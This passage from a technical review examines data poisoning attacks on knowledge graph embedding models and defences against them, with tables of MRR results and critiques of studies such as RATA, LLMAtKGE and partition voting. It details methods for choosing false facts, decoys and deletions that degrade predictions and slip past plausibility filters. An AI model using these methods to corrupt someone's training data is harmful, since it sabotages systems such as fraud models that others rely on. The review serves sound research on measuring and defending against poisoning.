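
TransE is affected for a different reason. Suppose Karl is at 0 on a line, the relation is a step of 1, Joe is at 1 and Bob is at 5. Karl plus the relation lands exactly on Joe, so Joe has a perfect score. Training on the added fact (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) pulls Karl towards Bob plus the relation, which is at 6. If Karl moves to 1, Karl plus the relation is at 2. The distance to Joe then rises from 0 to 1, while the distance to Bob falls from 4 to 3.

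### Results for the three patterns

The next table shows MRR on the WN18RR targets. For each pattern, it gives the lowest MRR of the three variants, which makes the attacks look slightly more effective than they are. Composition adds four facts per target instead of the usual two.

| Model | No attack | Random, near target | Embedding shift | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
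| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that symmetry additions cut MRR by 33% to 36% across the four models. They give 33% for ComplEx, but a fall from 0.89 to 0.56 is 37%. The result for TransE is much less impressive than its percentage alone would indicate, because random additions lowered its MRR to 0.28 and the embedding-shift attack did just as well as symmetry.

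On FB15k-237, the symmetry attack cut MRR by 16% to 25%. DistMult's MRR fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.46. The other three models ended at 0.51 to 0.53, only 0.03 to 0.07 below their scores after random additions near the target. The composition attack did about as well as random additions, and so did the inversion attack, which had no inverse relations to exploit.

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the effect on DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE to symmetric scoring functions, but only DistMult's is strictly symmetric. ComplEx probably fell as far as DistMult because many WN18RR targets involve symmetric relations, for which ComplEx has no reason to learn a large r″. Results on WN18, where leaked inverses make one-way relations easy to predict too, support this explanation. Symmetry additions there lowered ComplEx's MRR only from 0.99 to 0.89, while DistMult's fell from 0.82 to 0.50.

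The drop in MRR can also make the attack look more powerful than it is. For ComplEx on WN18RR, Hits@1 fell from 0.84 to 0.24, and MRR after the attack was 0.56. The targets that did not rank first therefore had an average reciprocal rank of (0.56 − 0.24) / 0.76 = 0.42, so most were probably second or third, as we would expect from one decoy per query. After the best deletions against DistMult in the attribution study, the same calculation gives 0.11, or about ninth place. An attacker who only wants to change the top answer can use a decoy, but pushing Joe off a list of ten names this way would take at least ten rivals.

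### Why composition helped TransE

All three composition attacks backfired on TransE, raising its MRR on WN18RR by at least 49%. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that TransE is good at using composition patterns but WN18RR contains none, so adding some would improve the model's predictions on all facts, including the targets. They checked the decoys, which had improved too.

This check is weak because the attack is supposed to improve the decoys. A better check would use test facts that were neither targets nor decoys, but the study doesn't report results for these. Its other results also suggest that composition can't fully explain the improvement. One of the symmetry attacks, which adds no composition pattern, raised TransE's MRR from 0.36 to 0.57, as much as any composition attack did. The extra facts alone can't explain it either, since adding the same number of random facts left MRR at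 0.34.

On WN18, two of the three composition attacks lowered TransE's MRR from 0.65 to 0.53 and 0.58, and the third raised it to 0.67. Random additions lowered it more than any of the three, to 0.50.

Another possibility is that the added facts happened to displace a wrong answer from first place. Before the attack, TransE's Hits@1 on the WN18RR targets was only 0.03, so a wrong answer almost always ranked first. That answer may have been the subject itself, because TransE does best on a symmetric relation with a relation vector near zero, which makes the subject the closest entity to "subject plus relation". Displacing it would move many targets from second place to first, and Hits@1 did rise to between 0.27 and 0.36 in the four attacks that helped. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by checking which entity ranked first before and after the attack.

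### Staying below a limit on exposure

All these attackers read the model's vectors. An attacker who can't might train a surrogate model and hope that the poison transfers to the target. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021), an earlier paper on the ROAR attack, suggests that poison could transfer between TransE and TransR because the two models behave similarly.

In *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021) let the attacker see the model's scores but not its parameters. They also cap the total risk of discovery, defining the risk of adding a fact as 1 minus its plausibility because a moderator might screen new facts with the embedding model itself. With a cap of 1, the attacker could add ten facts with plausibility 0.9 or two with plausibility 0.5.

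The attack, RATA, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Three neural networks choose the subject, the relation and the object of each false fact in turn. On FB15k this replaces one choice among 300 billion triples with three choices among about 31,000 options in total. After T steps the program receives the reward

(1 − 1/T + ε) × (drop in the target's score)

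where ε is a small constant. The first factor favours long sequences, and within a fixed budget a longer sequence has to use less risky facts.

Banerjee and colleagues report that RATA matches the best earlier attacks at a fraction of their risk. Under CRIAGE's formula, this looks difficult because the effect of an added fact is roughly proportional to 1 − φ, which Banerjee and colleagues also count as its risk. Ten facts with plausibility 0.9 would then have about the same total effect as one fact with plausibility 0, so any advantage must come from choosing facts whose effects are in better directions or reinforce each other.

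RATA also requires considerable access. Its reward depends on the target's score after retraining, so the attacker must see the results of many trial poisonings. This is feasible with a surrogate model but hardly with a live system.

### Rules learned from the graph

Betz and colleagues learn their rules from the training graph alone, by running a program called AnyBURL for 100 seconds. It gives each rule a confidence, the share of the rule's predictions that are correct. They use the rule with the highest confidence that predicts the target to choose which facts to attack. One of their FB15k-237 targets is the Japanese nationality of a voice actor, Miyuki Sawashiro. The rule, which has a confidence of 0.76, is that people have the nationality of the country they were born in. The supporting facts are that she was born in Tokyo and that Tokyo is in Japan.

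To add a false fact, the attacker copies one of the supporting facts and replaces one entity with a random one that never appears in that position with that relation. In the bank's graph, the result might be (Karl, owns, Dublin). Such facts take about 0.05 seconds to produce, but they are deliberately nonsensical, so a simple check of entity types would catch many of them.

Betz and colleagues also found a flaw in the attribution study's evaluation code. After an attack, the code stopped filtering out the deleted facts and all test facts that weren't targets, so these correct answers could outrank a target and count as damage from the attack. In one example, the change in filtering lowered MRR from 1.00 to 0.76 with no attack, and the attack itself lowered it only from 0.76 to 0.62.

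Betz and colleagues fixed the filter, averaged five runs and added the missing control, a model retrained on the unedited graph. On FB15k-237, retraining alone lowered MRR to between 0.82 and 0.87. Regression to the mean therefore explains part of the attribution study's fall to about 0.65 after random edits, and the filter probably explains most of the rest. With the corrected filter, the best deletions on FB15k-237 lowered MRR by only 0.04 to 0.05 more than retraining did. Deletions on WN18RR still had large effects. They left out Gradient Rollback because its developers had pointed to possible mistakes in the implementation, which casts doubt on its poor results in the attribution study.

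The table gives MRR after one addition per target under the corrected procedure, first for WN18RR and then for FB15k-237.

| Additions | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, retrained only | 0.993 / 0.870 | 0.983 / 0.865 | 0.999 / 0.820 |
| Random, near target | 0.995 / 0.870 | 0.982 / 0.863 | 0.999 / 0.788 |
| Embedding shift | 0.989 / 0.853 | 0.974 / 0.859 | 1.000 / 0.779 |
| Altered influential fact, best measure | 0.890 / 0.828 | 0.887 / 0.845 | 0.927 / 0.793 |
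| Rules | 0.876 / 0.843 | 0.874 / 0.856 | 0.878 / 0.799 |

On WN18RR, the rule-based attacker did the most damage to all three models without access to any of them. On FB15k-237, no attack lowered MRR by more than about 0.04 beyond the effect of retraining, and against ConvE the rule-based attacker did slightly less damage than random additions. A graph can contain a lot of other evidence about an entity. In Sawashiro's case, it also records that she lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor.

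The WN18RR figures also show how these additions work. Betz and colleagues note that the typical WN18RR target has its reverse in the training graph. Replacing o in the reverse fact (o, r, s) with another entity x gives (x, r, s), the same fact a symmetry attack adds to raise the decoy (s, r, x). A single decoy affects only one of the target's two queries and should push the true answer down one place. Under the rule-based attack, about 24% of the ranks lost first place, out of a possible 50%, and those that did had an average reciprocal rank of 0.47 to 0.50, almost exactly second place.

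### Attacks that use language models

PLM-Attack (Guangqian Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses its language model to turn the text of each fact into a vector. It combines these vectors with information from its random walks to find the neighbouring fact that most influences the target.

LLMAtKGE, an attack by Li and colleagues, uses two language models with about eight billion parameters each. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 shortens the list of candidates, and Qwen3-8B chooses the edit. To give Llama information about the wider graph, Li and colleagues train TransE, an embedding model, on the graph alone. They then repeatedly average each entity's vector with those of its neighbours and feed the result to Llama ahead of the text.

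The prompt for WN18RR includes a worked example in which the right fact to delete is the reverse of the target. The example shows the most useful trick on that graph, but the attack doesn't depend on the example. Deletions lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.21 with the example and 0.24 without it. Adding descriptions of the entities but no example made the attack weaker, leaving MRR at 0.32.

To add a false fact, the attacker replaces one entity in the influential fact with another that is two or three steps away from the target. The attacker ranks the possible replacements by three measures of centrality and keeps the top 30 from each: PageRank, how often an entity lies on the shortest paths between others, and how close it is to all the others. This left an average of 46 candidates on WN18RR and 58 on FB15k-237, from which Qwen chooses the replacement.

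For the target that links "feverish" to "pyrexia", Qwen's output gave "unfitness" as the decoy to replace "pyrexia", with the explanation that it also concerns being unwell but has a different adjective. The attacker then makes another symmetry addition, the false fact that "unfitness" is related to "feverish".

The final table shows MRR after one addition per target in Li and colleagues' experiments, again with WN18RR first and FB15k-237 second.

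| Additions | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 / 0.66 | 0.97 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.74 |
| Rules | 0.86 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.65 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| PLM-Attack | 0.94 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.90 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.74 |
| LLMAtKGE | 0.92 / 0.67 | 0.91 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.65 |
| Influence function (white-box) | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.75 |

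Li and colleagues say that LLMAtKGE outperforms the strongest black-box attacks in most cases. For additions on WN18RR, it did more damage than PLM-Attack to all four models, but the much simpler rule-based attack did more damage than LLMAtKGE to DistMult and ComplEx and about the same to the other two.

The FB15k-237 figures are harder to trust. Random additions gave MRRs of 0.66 to 0.74, close to those in the attribution study. With the corrected filter, Betz and colleagues measured 0.79 to 0.87 for three of the same models. Li and colleagues based their target selection on the same kind of protocol, so their results may have the same flaw. LLMAtKGE's one clear advantage on this graph, against TransE, needs to be retested with the corrected filter and several random seeds.

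## Lowering accuracy across the whole graph

An attacker who only wants the bank to stop trusting its fraud model benefits from any wrong prediction, so they try to lower the model's average accuracy, usually measured by MRR on the whole test set.

An attacker without a target can't narrow the search to a short list of neighbouring facts. With a budget of 2% on FB15k-237, the attacker has to choose about 5,400 of 272,115 training facts without knowing which queries the model will be given. The attacker needs facts that many predictions depend on, because a fact that supports only one is of almost no use. The test set yields 40,932 ranks, so pushing one correct answer from first place to last lowers MRR by only about 0.00002.

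Researchers measure the damage over every test triple instead of selecting highly ranked targets, so regression to the mean can't inflate the result in that way.

### Damage from random edits

Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of random edits to the training data. They trained five models on five graphs, corrupting between 1% and 64% of the training examples, with five random seeds for each setting. Each of their training examples is a subject and a relation with a list of all the known objects. The corruption replaces the subject or the relation with a random one, so Karl's accounts might all become Bob's.

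On four of the graphs, nearly all the models had clearly lost accuracy at 32% and 64% corruption. The decline began at lower levels on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, and two models were much worse at 8% on FB15k-237. On NELL-995-h100, corruption had little or no effect. Small amounts sometimes raised MRR, as with DistMult on UMLS. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the models from fitting the training facts too closely.

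These results probably overstate the models' robustness to a poisoned graph. The study corrupts a share of each batch during training. If the corrupted examples change from pass to pass, as this procedure implies, a model trained with 8% corruption is still trained on each true fact in about 92 of 100 passes. An attacker who edits the graph before training removes a true fact from every pass. When Memariani and colleagues corrupted a random 6% of the facts in NELL-995-h100 before training, MRR fell by 3% to 12%, depending on the model.

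Kapoor and colleagues also tried inverting the list of objects, which swaps the right and wrong answers. On the three larger graphs, inverting 0.1% of the lists reduced MRR almost to zero. But 0.1% is a misleading measure of the attack's size, since on WN18RR it adds about 3.5 million false facts, roughly forty times the size of the training set.

### Deleting the examples of a rule

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, consider an attacker who sees the training graph but neither the test triples nor the victim model. They assume that a fact matters to many predictions if it helps a model learn a general rule. To find such facts, the attacker runs NCRL, a neural network that learns rules from a graph and gives each a confidence. In the bank's graph, one rule might be

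deposits_into(x, z) and is_owned_by(z, y) ⇒ affiliated_with(x, y)

For each relation, the attacker keeps the 50 most confident rules that predict it and applies them to the graph. A training fact that follows from one of these rules receives the rule's confidence as a score. The attacker combines each fact's scores, for instance by averaging them, and deletes the facts with the highest combined scores.

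Deleting conclusions could lower accuracy even though the rest of the graph already implies them. Each known affiliation between a depositor and an account's owner is an example from which a model can learn that deposits are a sign of affiliation. Deleting many such examples could weaken every prediction that relies on the pattern. The targeted attack of Betz and colleagues deletes premises so that the rule no longer yields the target.

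To add false facts, the attacker takes the ten least confident rules for each relation and makes them worse by replacing one relation in the premise. The attacker chooses the relation that most often occurs at the same entities as the original, because a random replacement would often produce a rule that never applies, such as one that requires a place to have a job. The attacker then applies the altered rules to the graph and adds a sample of their conclusions.

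The table gives MRR with a budget of 10% of the training facts, first for WN18RR and then for FB15k-237. CompGCN is a graph neural network, and RNNLogic predicts using learned rules.

| Model | No attack | Random deletions | Rule-based deletions | Random additions | Rule-based additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.202 / 0.294 | 0.183 / 0.268 | 0.179 / 0.267 | 0.187 / 0.248 | 0.154 / 0.248 |
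| DistMult | 0.393 / 0.254 | 0.355 / 0.235 | 0.334 / 0.231 | 0.396 / 0.257 | 0.244 / 0.239 |
| ComplEx | 0.449 / 0.270 | 0.401 / 0.251 | 0.387 / 0.249 | 0.440 / 0.276 | 0.333 / 0.259 |
| CompGCN | 0.464 / 0.352 | 0.405 / 0.304 | 0.376 / 0.317 | 0.444 / 0.346 | 0.458 / 0.348 |
| RNNLogic | 0.464 / 0.331 | 0.403 / 0.292 | 0.329 / 0.250 | 0.441 / 0.332 | 0.394 / 0.324 |

For most models, losing 10% of the facts matters more than which facts they lose. On FB15k-237, the MRR of TransE, DistMult and ComplEx fell less than 0.005 further under rule-based deletions than under random ones, and CompGCN's fell further under random ones. The tables give no measure of spread, so such small differences mean little. The exception is RNNLogic, whose MRR on WN18RR fell by 29% under the rule-based attack (the paper's text gives 21%) and by 13% under random deletions. This is unsurprising, since RNNLogic depends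 on the kind of rules the attacker is trying to remove.

The additions had a much clearer effect on WN18RR. Random false facts left DistMult's MRR at 0.396, but the rule-based ones lowered it to 0.244. Hits@10 fell only from 0.529 to 0.477, so most of the correct answers near the top stayed there. The false conclusions probably raised one or two wrong answers above them, as decoys do in a targeted attack. CompGCN's scores hardly changed.

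Zhao and colleagues also adapted two of the targeted attacks by Bhardwaj and colleagues, using random training facts as the targets and TransE as the model. On WN18RR, their deletions did less damage than random deletions to six of the seven victim models. Finding the facts that support one target at a time seems a poor way to find the facts that matter most overall. The test may be unfair to these attacks, though, because the models train directly on the target facts and may need little support from neighbouring facts to score them highly.

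### Sorting facts by their scores

The attack in *When Confidence Turns Against You* needs no rules, only the victim's plausibility scores for the training facts. Memariani and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a surrogate model and use it to score every training fact, as a stand-in for querying the victim.
2. Sort the facts by score and divide them into ten equal groups, from Q1 (lowest) to Q10 (highest).
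3. Pick one group and draw facts from it at random until they make up 2%, 4% or 6% of the training set. At 6%, the attacker corrupts six in every ten facts in the group.
4. Replace the subject, relation or object of each drawn fact with a random one.
5. Train the victim on the edited graph and compare its MRR with that of a clean model.

The attacker uses only the order of the scores, so converting them to values between 0 and 1 does not hide anything the attacker needs.

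The experiment covered eight models and five graphs with six seeds each. The baseline made the same kind of edits to random facts. Memariani and colleagues report 9,792 runs, but the design they describe comes to 8,160 (9,792 would fit six graphs). The table averages their results over the eight models at the 6% budget. For each model, the "best group" is the one whose corruption lowered MRR most.

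| Graph | Density | Fall in MRR, random edits | Fall in MRR, best group | Most damaging groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 205 | 9.1% | 13.4% | Middle to high scores |
| UMLS | 97 | 13.5% | 15.5% | Middle to high scores |
| FB15k-237 | 43 | 6.3% | 9.2% | Middle to high scores |
| NELL-995-h100 | 5.2 | 6.9% | 12.2% | Often low to middle |
| WN18RR | 4.5 | 13.7% | 19.4% | Often low to middle |

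Zhao and colleagues attribute the greater damage on WN18RR to its sparseness, but they tested only two graphs. Across five graphs, density predicts damage poorly. Random edits hurt UMLS, the second densest graph, about as much as WN18RR, the sparsest. FB15k-237 and NELL-995-h100 also lost similar amounts, although FB15k-237 is eight times as dense. Density seems more closely related to which facts are worth corrupting.

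MRR fell the most for DualE, a model that represents entities and relations with an extended kind of complex number. On WN18RR, corrupting 6% of the facts from the most damaging group cut DualE's MRR by 44.5%. Random edits cut it by 30.9%, so choosing the group accounts for less than a third of the damage.

These results don't show whether sorting by score is better or worse than using rules. Memariani and colleagues did not test Zhao and colleagues' attack, because it needs a separate rule-learning stage and its code was not public.

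### The best of ten against one

The 6% results are part of a larger table covering 120 combinations of graph, model and budget. The best group did more damage than random edits in 115 of them. This comparison favors the groups, because Memariani and colleagues used the test results to pick the best of ten groups and compared it with a single random baseline. If the choice of group made no difference, each of these eleven alternatives would be equally likely to do the most damage, and random edits would do the most damage in about 11 combinations. They did so in five. For example, random edits cut RotatE's MRR on UMLS by 10.1% at the 6% budget, while the best group cut it by only 6.3%.

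Picking the best of the ten groups also exaggerates the effect. If the eleven average falls differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best group would still beat the random baseline by about 1.5 points on average. Luck could easily explain ComplEx's result on UMLS at the 6% budget, where the fall was 16.9% under the best group and 14.9% under random edits. It is a much less likely explanation for TransH, a relative of TransE, which lost 20.6% on KINSHIP under the best group and 5.9% under random edits.

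Another sign of noise is that damage doesn't always grow with the budget. For the model Keci on FB15k-237, the best group lowered MRR by 12.9% at a budget of 2%, 10.8% at 4% and 11.8% at 6%. DualE's MRR on WN18RR fell by 37.7%, 32.4% and 44.5% at the same budgets. Tripling the number of false facts should normally do clearly more harm, so chance in training or in which facts were drawn may change the results by several percentage points, even after averaging over six seeds.

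A real attacker would also have to pick a group before seeing any test results, so a fairer experiment would use validation data to choose the group.

Memariani and colleagues also ran a paired t-test for each group, comparing the six attacked runs with the six random-edit runs that used the same seeds. Unlike the table of winners, these tests show whether a difference is large relative to the variation between runs. But 120 combinations with ten groups each make 1,200 tests, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. At its threshold of p < 0.05, chance alone would make about 60 tests significant, half of them in the attacker's favour.

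The pattern of significant results is more convincing than any single result. On the three dense graphs, significant results cluster in the upper groups and rarely appear in the lower half, whereas false positives should be spread evenly. The ten tests in a combination share the same six random-edit runs, so an unusually harmless set of random edits could make many groups look effective at once, but it would not favour the upper groups. The finding that middle-to-high scores matter most in dense graphs therefore seems fairly sound. The evidence for low scores in sparse graphs is weaker because the most damaging group there varied with the model and the budget.

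### Comparing a fact with its rivals

Sorting all facts by raw score has the drawback that each relation can have its own range of scores. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues instead compare each fact with the other possible answers to the same query:

margin(s, r, o) = f(s, r, o) − b(s, r)

Here the boundary b(s, r) is the 99th percentile of the scores of all entities that the training graph does not list as objects for s and r. If (Karl, owns, Account42) scores 5 and its boundary is 3, its margin is 2. If (Joe, deposits_into, Account42) scores 7 and its boundary is 8, its margin is −1. The deposit triple has the higher score, but the model separates it less clearly from the unlisted entities.

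A margin of zero corresponds to very different ranks on different graphs. About 145 unlisted entities score above the boundary on FB15k-237, but only about one does on KINSHIP, which has 104 entities.

The experiment covered 2,520 configurations across seven graphs, six models and five budgets from 2% to 10%. The attacker either deleted or added facts, choosing them at random, from the lowest margins, from the highest margins, or from one of three bands in between. Memariani and colleagues then repeated the design with an ensemble of surrogate models, averaging each fact's percentile rank across the surrogates so that the attacker doesn't need the victim's scores. With 42 clean models, the total was 5,082.

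Deleting facts from the middle bands did the most damage in most cases. Memariani and colleagues suggest that the model has barely learned the facts with the lowest margins, so it loses little without them, and that other facts support those with the highest margins. Facts in between affect the rankings but have less support from other facts.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the score groups. For each combination of graph, model and budget, the table gives only the largest fall in accuracy among the six ways of choosing facts, so it doesn't show how much more damage a middle band did than random deletion. Three of the six choices are middle bands, so one of them would cause the largest fall half the time by chance. The study also reports no repeated seeds or significance tests.

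Keci's results on FB15k-237 show why repeated runs would help. The largest fall in its MRR was 23.7% at a budget of 6%, 12.3% at 8% and 60.9% at 10%. The 60.9% figure also appears in the ensemble's results. The two experiments chose their facts differently, so the figure most likely comes from a set of random deletions that they share. A fall this large may just mean that one of Keci's training runs failed.

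Attacks guided by the ensemble often did as much damage as attacks guided by the victim's own scores, and sometimes more. On WN18RR at the 10% budget, the largest drop for DistMult was 30.6% with the ensemble and 17.9% with its own scores. For ComplEx, the drops were 32.8% and 22.3%. If these differences are reliable, an attacker who can train several surrogates loses little by not having access to the victim's scores.

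### False facts that raise accuracy

For additions, the attacker takes a random training fact and replaces its object with an unlisted entity from the chosen part of the margin range. Objects with low margins usually did the most harm, because the model must learn to accept answers it had ranked near the bottom. Additions were still generally less harmful than deletions. On WN18RR at the 10% budget, the largest falls across the six models ranged from 1.5% to 14.2% for additions and from 14.7% to 37.3% for deletions.

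Adding the objects with the highest margins often improved the model. On CoDEx-S, a small graph of general knowledge, the best additions at the 10% budget raised MRR by 11.4% for DistMult and 9.7% for ComplEx. On WN18RR, additions at a budget of only 2% raised MRR by 15.1% for ComplEx, but MuRE did not improve at any budget.

The graphs are incomplete, so some of the unlisted facts that the model scores highest are probably true. Memariani and colleagues describe the method as a form of self-training, in which a model is trained on its own highest-scoring predictions. Adding one of these facts to the graph also stops training from using it as a negative example. An attacker who avoids detection by adding plausible facts that they assume are false may therefore add some that are true and help the victim.

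However, some of the gain may not be real. The procedure rejects an added fact only if it is already in the training graph or the attacker has already chosen it. Test facts are true facts missing from the training graph, so a good model will rank many of them highly, and the attacker may add some of them. That would put test answers into the training data, which random additions would do much less often.

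Filtered ranking could cause a similar problem. If the evaluation treats the added facts as known, it removes them from the candidates. An added object with a high margin is one of the strongest rivals to the correct answer, so removing it would raise MRR even if the model had learned nothing. Deletions would lower MRR because the deleted true facts would return as rivals, as Betz and colleagues found in the code of an earlier study. Neither paper by Memariani and colleagues states whether the filter used the original graph or the edited one. Repeating the additions with the original filter and with all validation and test facts excluded would show how much of the improvement remains.

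### Why plausibility is not influence

A fact's score measures how well it fits the trained model. Its influence is how much the model would change if it were trained without that fact. This depends heavily on what other evidence the graph contains.

A one-dimensional example similar to TransE shows how the two can differ. Suppose each fact pulls an entity towards some point, and the entity settles at the average of those points. Karl has 50 facts that all pull him towards 1, so he settles at 1 and every fact has a perfect score of 0. Bob has two facts, which pull him towards 0 and 2. He also settles at 1, but each of his facts misses by 1 and scores −1.

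The attacker now replaces one of Karl's facts and the fact pulling Bob towards 2 with false facts that pull towards 3. Karl moves to 1.04 and Bob to 1.5. Bob's original facts were less plausible, but corrupting one of them moved him more than twelve times as far as Karl.

Memariani and colleagues use the same idea to explain their results for the score groups. In a dense graph, many other facts often support the highest-scoring ones, so the most damaging facts tend to score slightly lower, in Q7 to Q9. In a sparse graph, a low-scoring fact may be much of the evidence about a rare entity. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not measure how much support the facts in each group had. A direct test would sort facts by the number of other facts about their entities and check whether this number predicts damage better than the score does.

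An untargeted attacker can't rely only on the amount of other evidence either, because an entity with few facts probably appears in few test queries. Suppose Karl and Bob appear in the test set in proportion to their training facts. One edit then moves Karl's embedding about a twenty-fifth as far as a similar edit moves Bob's, but it affects 25 times as many predictions, so the total change in scores is roughly the same. The effect on ranks can still differ, since many tiny shifts may leave every ranking unchanged, while one large shift can push a correct answer far down the list.

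## Protecting the training graph and the model

Anyone who retrains a model on an editable graph has to find a few harmful edits, or make them harmless, without knowing which predictions they target. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2025) surveyed the literature up to September 2024 and found only one study on defending KGE models against deliberate attacks. Defences for classifiers are more advanced, and some have mathematical guarantees.

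### Removing outliers

Data sanitisation means deleting suspicious training examples and training on the rest. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two filters for a classifier with two classes. The sphere filter removes examples too far from the average of their class. The slab filter also removes distant examples, but measures distance only along the line joining the two class averages.

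Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a better attack, so they calculate a limit on the damage that any attack could do. For any model θ, let

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example that passes the filter)

where ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything that passes the filter. If the attacker adds 30% poison, this model's total loss is at most 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model can't exceed 0.09 either, whatever the attacker adds. Its loss on the clean data alone is no higher than that. The defender then searches for the θ that gives the lowest limit.

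The argument assumes that losses on the clean training data and on new data are similar, and that the filter removes few clean examples that matter. It also assumes a convex loss, which has no poor local minima where training could get stuck. The attacker may know the filter and all the clean data.

How well the filters work depends on the dataset. When the filters used the true class averages, none of Steinhardt and colleagues' attacks raised an SVM's error above 4% on images of 1s and 7s or of dogs and fish, even with 30% poison. The calculated limits on the error were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to build harmful examples that pass the filters.

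A real defender has to estimate the class averages from data that may already contain poison. In that setting, 30% poison raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. The poisoned examples shifted the averages, which rotated the slab until those examples fitted inside it. With 5% poison or less, the classifier was still safe on the digits.

Defenders can avoid this problem by fitting the filter to clean data that the attacker can't alter. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses such filters for models that learn from a stream of examples. In some cases, a strict enough threshold prevents the attacker from producing the parameters they want, however many poisoned examples they add, while a looser one can let them succeed with fairly few. Clean data may be expensive, though, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018)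 points out that a defender with enough of it could train on that alone.

### Filtering facts

The limit on the loss doesn't carry over to KGE models, because their loss isn't convex. Training may stop well above the minimum, in which case the argument about the lowest total loss fails.

Filtering is also harder. An image has pixels before training begins, but a triple has no position until the model learns its vectors, and by then any poison has helped shape them. A defender can reduce this problem by scoring new triples with the previous model before training on them. But new facts are useful partly because the old model could not predict them, so many true ones will look implausible.

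False facts can look plausible. The RATA attack of Banerjee and colleagues limits how implausible its added facts can be, in anticipation of screening for odd ones. Sharma and colleagues describe MaSS as adding only facts that link entities of the types each relation allows.

To defend against their ROAR attack, Xi and colleagues tested a filter that deletes the facts that fit worst with the embeddings of the entities they link. The table shows how much the filter lowers Hits@5 on queries that the attacker did not target.

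| Facts removed | Vulnerability queries | Diagnosis queries | Freebase queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

On vulnerability queries, raising the filter from 10% to 30% lowered the success of ROAR's poisoning by 0.23 and ordinary accuracy by 0.21, a poor tradeoff. On the threat graph, even the 10% filter deletes almost 100,000 facts to catch perhaps a hundred false ones. Xi and colleagues did not redesign the attack to get past the filter. ROAR already favors facts that fit well, although it measures fit using the embeddings the poisoning is meant to produce.

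These filters also can't detect deletions, because a deleted fact leaves nothing to inspect. This is a serious gap, since deleting one fact did far more damage on WN18RR than adding one.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the influence of each poisoned example by dividing the training set into k separate parts, training one model on each, and having the models vote on every input. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the example itself, assigns each example to a part, so adding or removing one example never moves the others.

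Suppose 60 of 100 models vote for class A and 40 for class B. A poisoned example reaches only one model, and the worst it can do is turn a vote for A into a vote for B, which cuts A's lead by two. After nine poisoned examples A still leads by 51 to 49. A tenth could produce a tie, so A is sure to survive it only if the tie-breaking rule favours A. In general, the number of edits that can't change the result is

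⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − b) / 2⌋

where b is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With several rivals, the defender uses the one that gives the smallest result. Altering an example counts as two edits, a removal and an insertion, so a limit of nine edits covers only four altered examples.

The guarantee holds for deletions as well as additions, even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence, but it requires training each model on very little data. The last column of the table shows how many edits can be made with the vote still provably correct for half of the test images. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

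| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy without attack | Edits tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |

More models can give a stronger guarantee, but only if each can still learn from its share of the training data. Digits are easy enough to learn from 20 images per model. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, extra models lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee.

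The defence works much better when part of the data can be trusted. If the attacker can change only labels, all the models can share features learned from the unlabelled images. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee of partition voting by training several models on each example. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also describes bagging, which trains each model on a random subset and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples a defence can withstand depends on the minimum number of examples needed to learn the task. If so, partition voting is within a constant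 factor of the best possible defence, as long as its models need as little data as possible to learn the task.

### Dividing a knowledge graph

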